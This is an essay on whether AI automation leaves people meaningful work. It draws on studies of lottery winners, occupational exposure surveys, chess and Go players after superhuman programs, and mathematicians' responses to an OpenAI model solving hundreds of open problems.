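Lottery winners can choose at any age whether to work, and most go on working. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent stayed in work. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money, which would not support most people for life. But in one of the American studies the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. In Sweden many winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or to work shorter hours. Winners were more likely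 to stay in work if they found their jobs rewarding or saw work as central to who they were.

Because people want something from work besides pay, O'Neill and colleagues would prefer governments to guarantee everyone a job, in fields such as care or restoring the environment, instead of paying a basic income that might leave a "meaning vacuum". There is some evidence that government-created jobs can be good for people. In the 1930s the US Civilian Conservation Corps hired young men to do conservation work. According to Chan and colleagues, taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6 per cent to their lifetime earnings. In Arab countries, government employees are happier than private employees, although they have also tended to get better pay for less work. However, the Corps did work that needed doing, and under deep redundancy a government that guaranteed jobs would also have to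 create a need for the work.

### Which work machines might take

Automation could make people's lives more meaningful if it took mainly the work they find pointless. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether this is likely, using a survey that asked 2.7 million people about their jobs between 2013 and 2015. For each of 417 occupations, they averaged the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They compared this score with two estimates of how exposed the occupation was to automation. The first, from 2013, is the probability that computers could take over the occupation. The second, from 2023, is the share of its tasks that a language model, with suitable software, could help a person do in half the time.

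The table shows the scores that their fitted lines give for an occupation with no exposure and for one with complete exposure.

| Estimate of exposure | Score with no exposure | Score with complete exposure | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70% | 53% | 27% |
| 2023 | 60% | 64% | 1% |

In the 2013 estimate, the most exposed jobs were clearly the less satisfying and meaningful ones. The 2023 estimate no longer shows that pattern. O'Neill and colleagues say it may even have reversed, but the relationship explains only 1 per cent of the variation, which is very close to none. Teachers and therapists are among the workers who now look exposed.

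This does not mean that AI will replace them, because the two estimates measure different things. A teacher who can prepare lessons in half the time still has a class to teach. The survey also predates modern language models by years, so it cannot show how using them affects people's satisfaction with their work. But it does show that people can no longer assume machines will take only the dull jobs.

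Most jobs contain both kinds of work. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate computer-based tasks they knew well, 171 in all. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs. The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted AI to take it over. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness went with a 0.39-point increase in that wish on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less of their help with the more pointless tasks.

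If workers decided what to automate, they would probably keep most of the meaningful tasks. But their employers usually decide, and an employer who can save money by automating diagnosis has little reason to automate only record-keeping. Even workers who could choose might not keep the interesting tasks under deep redundancy, when machines would do them better.

### Chess and Go

Chess is thriving even though machines have played it better than people since Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though some people have several accounts and many never play. Players study with programs that can beat any of them, tournaments forbid the programs during play, and far more people watch human champions than watch programs play each other.

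People also seem to have become better at Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to compare each move with the one it would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' moves became significantly better. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good than in the past. Some of this must be imitation, since players could now learn openings from a machine, but human play did not stagnate.

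Lee himself retired in November 2019, at 36. He said that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals kept playing, so his reaction wasn't inevitable, but it wasn't foolish either. Unlike players who love the struggle, those who want to be the best at the game lose something when a machine can beat every human.

All this supports Danaher's view that people can live well by playing games, but chess is a weak test of it. Nobody outside the game ever needed the result of a match, so machines had no useful role to take from the players. The players also still lived in a world where people needed one another's work.

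### Mathematicians after 6 October

Mathematics is a harder case, because other people do need its results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covers 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. For 42 per cent there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The computing for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, less than a mathematician earns in a week. This is close to Bostrom's condition for the end of paid work, that machines do the job better and more cheaply, but only for the roughly one in ten problems on which the model succeeded.

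Alex Kontorovich, who heads the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human author of one proof would have received "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026)). Other mathematicians were grieving, as shown in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of what mathematicians wrote in the first few days after OpenAI's release. Nicholas Williams felt that solving problems no longer set mathematicians apart, and that this was sad for those who like solving them. Henry Wilton compared the release to a tsunami. He pointed out that open problems give mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress, so solving hundreds of them at once also takes some of that away.

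Roman Sauer responded differently. He was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", but he concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what a mathematician does, rather than retreat to whatever skills still seem uniquely human. These people chose to write in, so we can't tell from their letters how common each feeling was.

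Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes the effect on his wife, Dana Moshkovitz. For as long as he had known her, she had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, computers cannot feasibly find even slightly better approximations than they already do. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. Their nine-year-old son told her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

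Moshkovitz had lost a goal, but she had reason to feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it. Her earlier work remains an achievement, as Leibniz's calculus does. She found the proof so badly written that she needed another AI to help her read it, and she compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. She suspected that a more natural proof exists. She could also imagine a "heavenly" future in which mathematicians have creative ideas and AI helps check and carry them out.

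A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson disagrees. He thinks anyone may solve an open problem, and that mathematicians who want AI companies to leave their problems alone are defending their own careers rather than the public interest. He is right if the results are useful, and he expects some of them to be, once people understand the ideas. A surgeon who refused to give way to a safer machine would face the same objection. Chess is different from mathematics because its players can ban machines without harming anyone else.

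The greatest worry is about students. Henry Bradford wrote to Proofs and Prompts that a mathematician needs years of effort before contributing anything, and that bright young people may no longer have enough reason to make that effort. Professors often train doctoral students by giving them difficult but manageable problems, and AI can now solve many of these. Students who never start will not gain the knowledge that established mathematicians keep even when they lose a goal they were pursuing.

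### Solving problems and understanding them

Jacob Tsimerman expected something like this before the October release. When he won a Fields Medal in July 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He had already stopped taking doctoral students because he thought the profession might not survive, according to Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026). Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he ended his prize lecture by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and useful definitions as well as proofs. He said that some version of mathematics as it exists today would be lost, "and it's ok to grieve that".

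Klainerman, who also doubts that AI is close to improving itself without human direction, calls this prediction irresponsible because it demoralises young mathematicians. He thinks it rests on the mistaken belief that the purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. In his view, proofs confirm discoveries, but mathematicians are looking for concepts that explain why things are true. His best example is the equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. According to Klainerman, mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra.

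He also gives an example from his own work. He and others have proved that certain black holes are stable, but the papers run to well over two thousand pages. He can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows the essential reasons, so that people could understand a theorem already known to be true.

Part of this defence depends on machines remaining poor at inventing concepts, and Tsimerman doubts that they will. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said people once claimed that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never get beyond competition problems. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians. The October proofs support both views to some extent. Moshkovitz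 said the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a "completely new bizarre code". But an ingenious device for one proof is much less than Galois's theory, which changed a whole subject, so the question remains open.

The rest of Klainerman's defence would hold even if Tsimerman were right, because no machine can understand a theorem on a person's behalf. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Understanding AI, imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. Even then, he says, "the job would not be done, not even close." He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions.

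The experience of the mathematician William Thurston makes this less certain. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He was less successful at explaining his ideas, and other mathematicians abandoned the field, although there was much left to understand. Thurston concluded that people want to understand things for themselves and not just know the answers, but his rivals did not stay to work out what he had done. Litt's library has excellent guides, which Thurston's readers lacked. The first readers of OpenAI's papers lacked them too, if Moshkovitz's experience was typical.

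Mathematicians also want different things from their work. Klainerman says he most enjoys finding concepts that unify what he knows, and he would be glad to leave more of the proving to AI. Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He would therefore have more to grieve for than Klainerman, even if the two agreed about what AI will be able to do.

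Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, told the same congress in July that mathematicians had never had to rank their goals, because solving a hard problem usually meant understanding it better too. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he assumes that capable machines will arrive and asks what mathematical research is for. He would give more credit for checking results, explaining them clearly and making them part of what the next generation learns.

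For now, somebody needs this work. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements the computer checked in Lean matched the original problems. Aaronson reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Mathematicians have therefore not reached deep redundancy, even in the part of their subject where machines are strongest. They would come much closer to it if AI could also explain its proofs well and teach them to students. They could then spend their lives in Litt's library, but nobody else would need what they found there.
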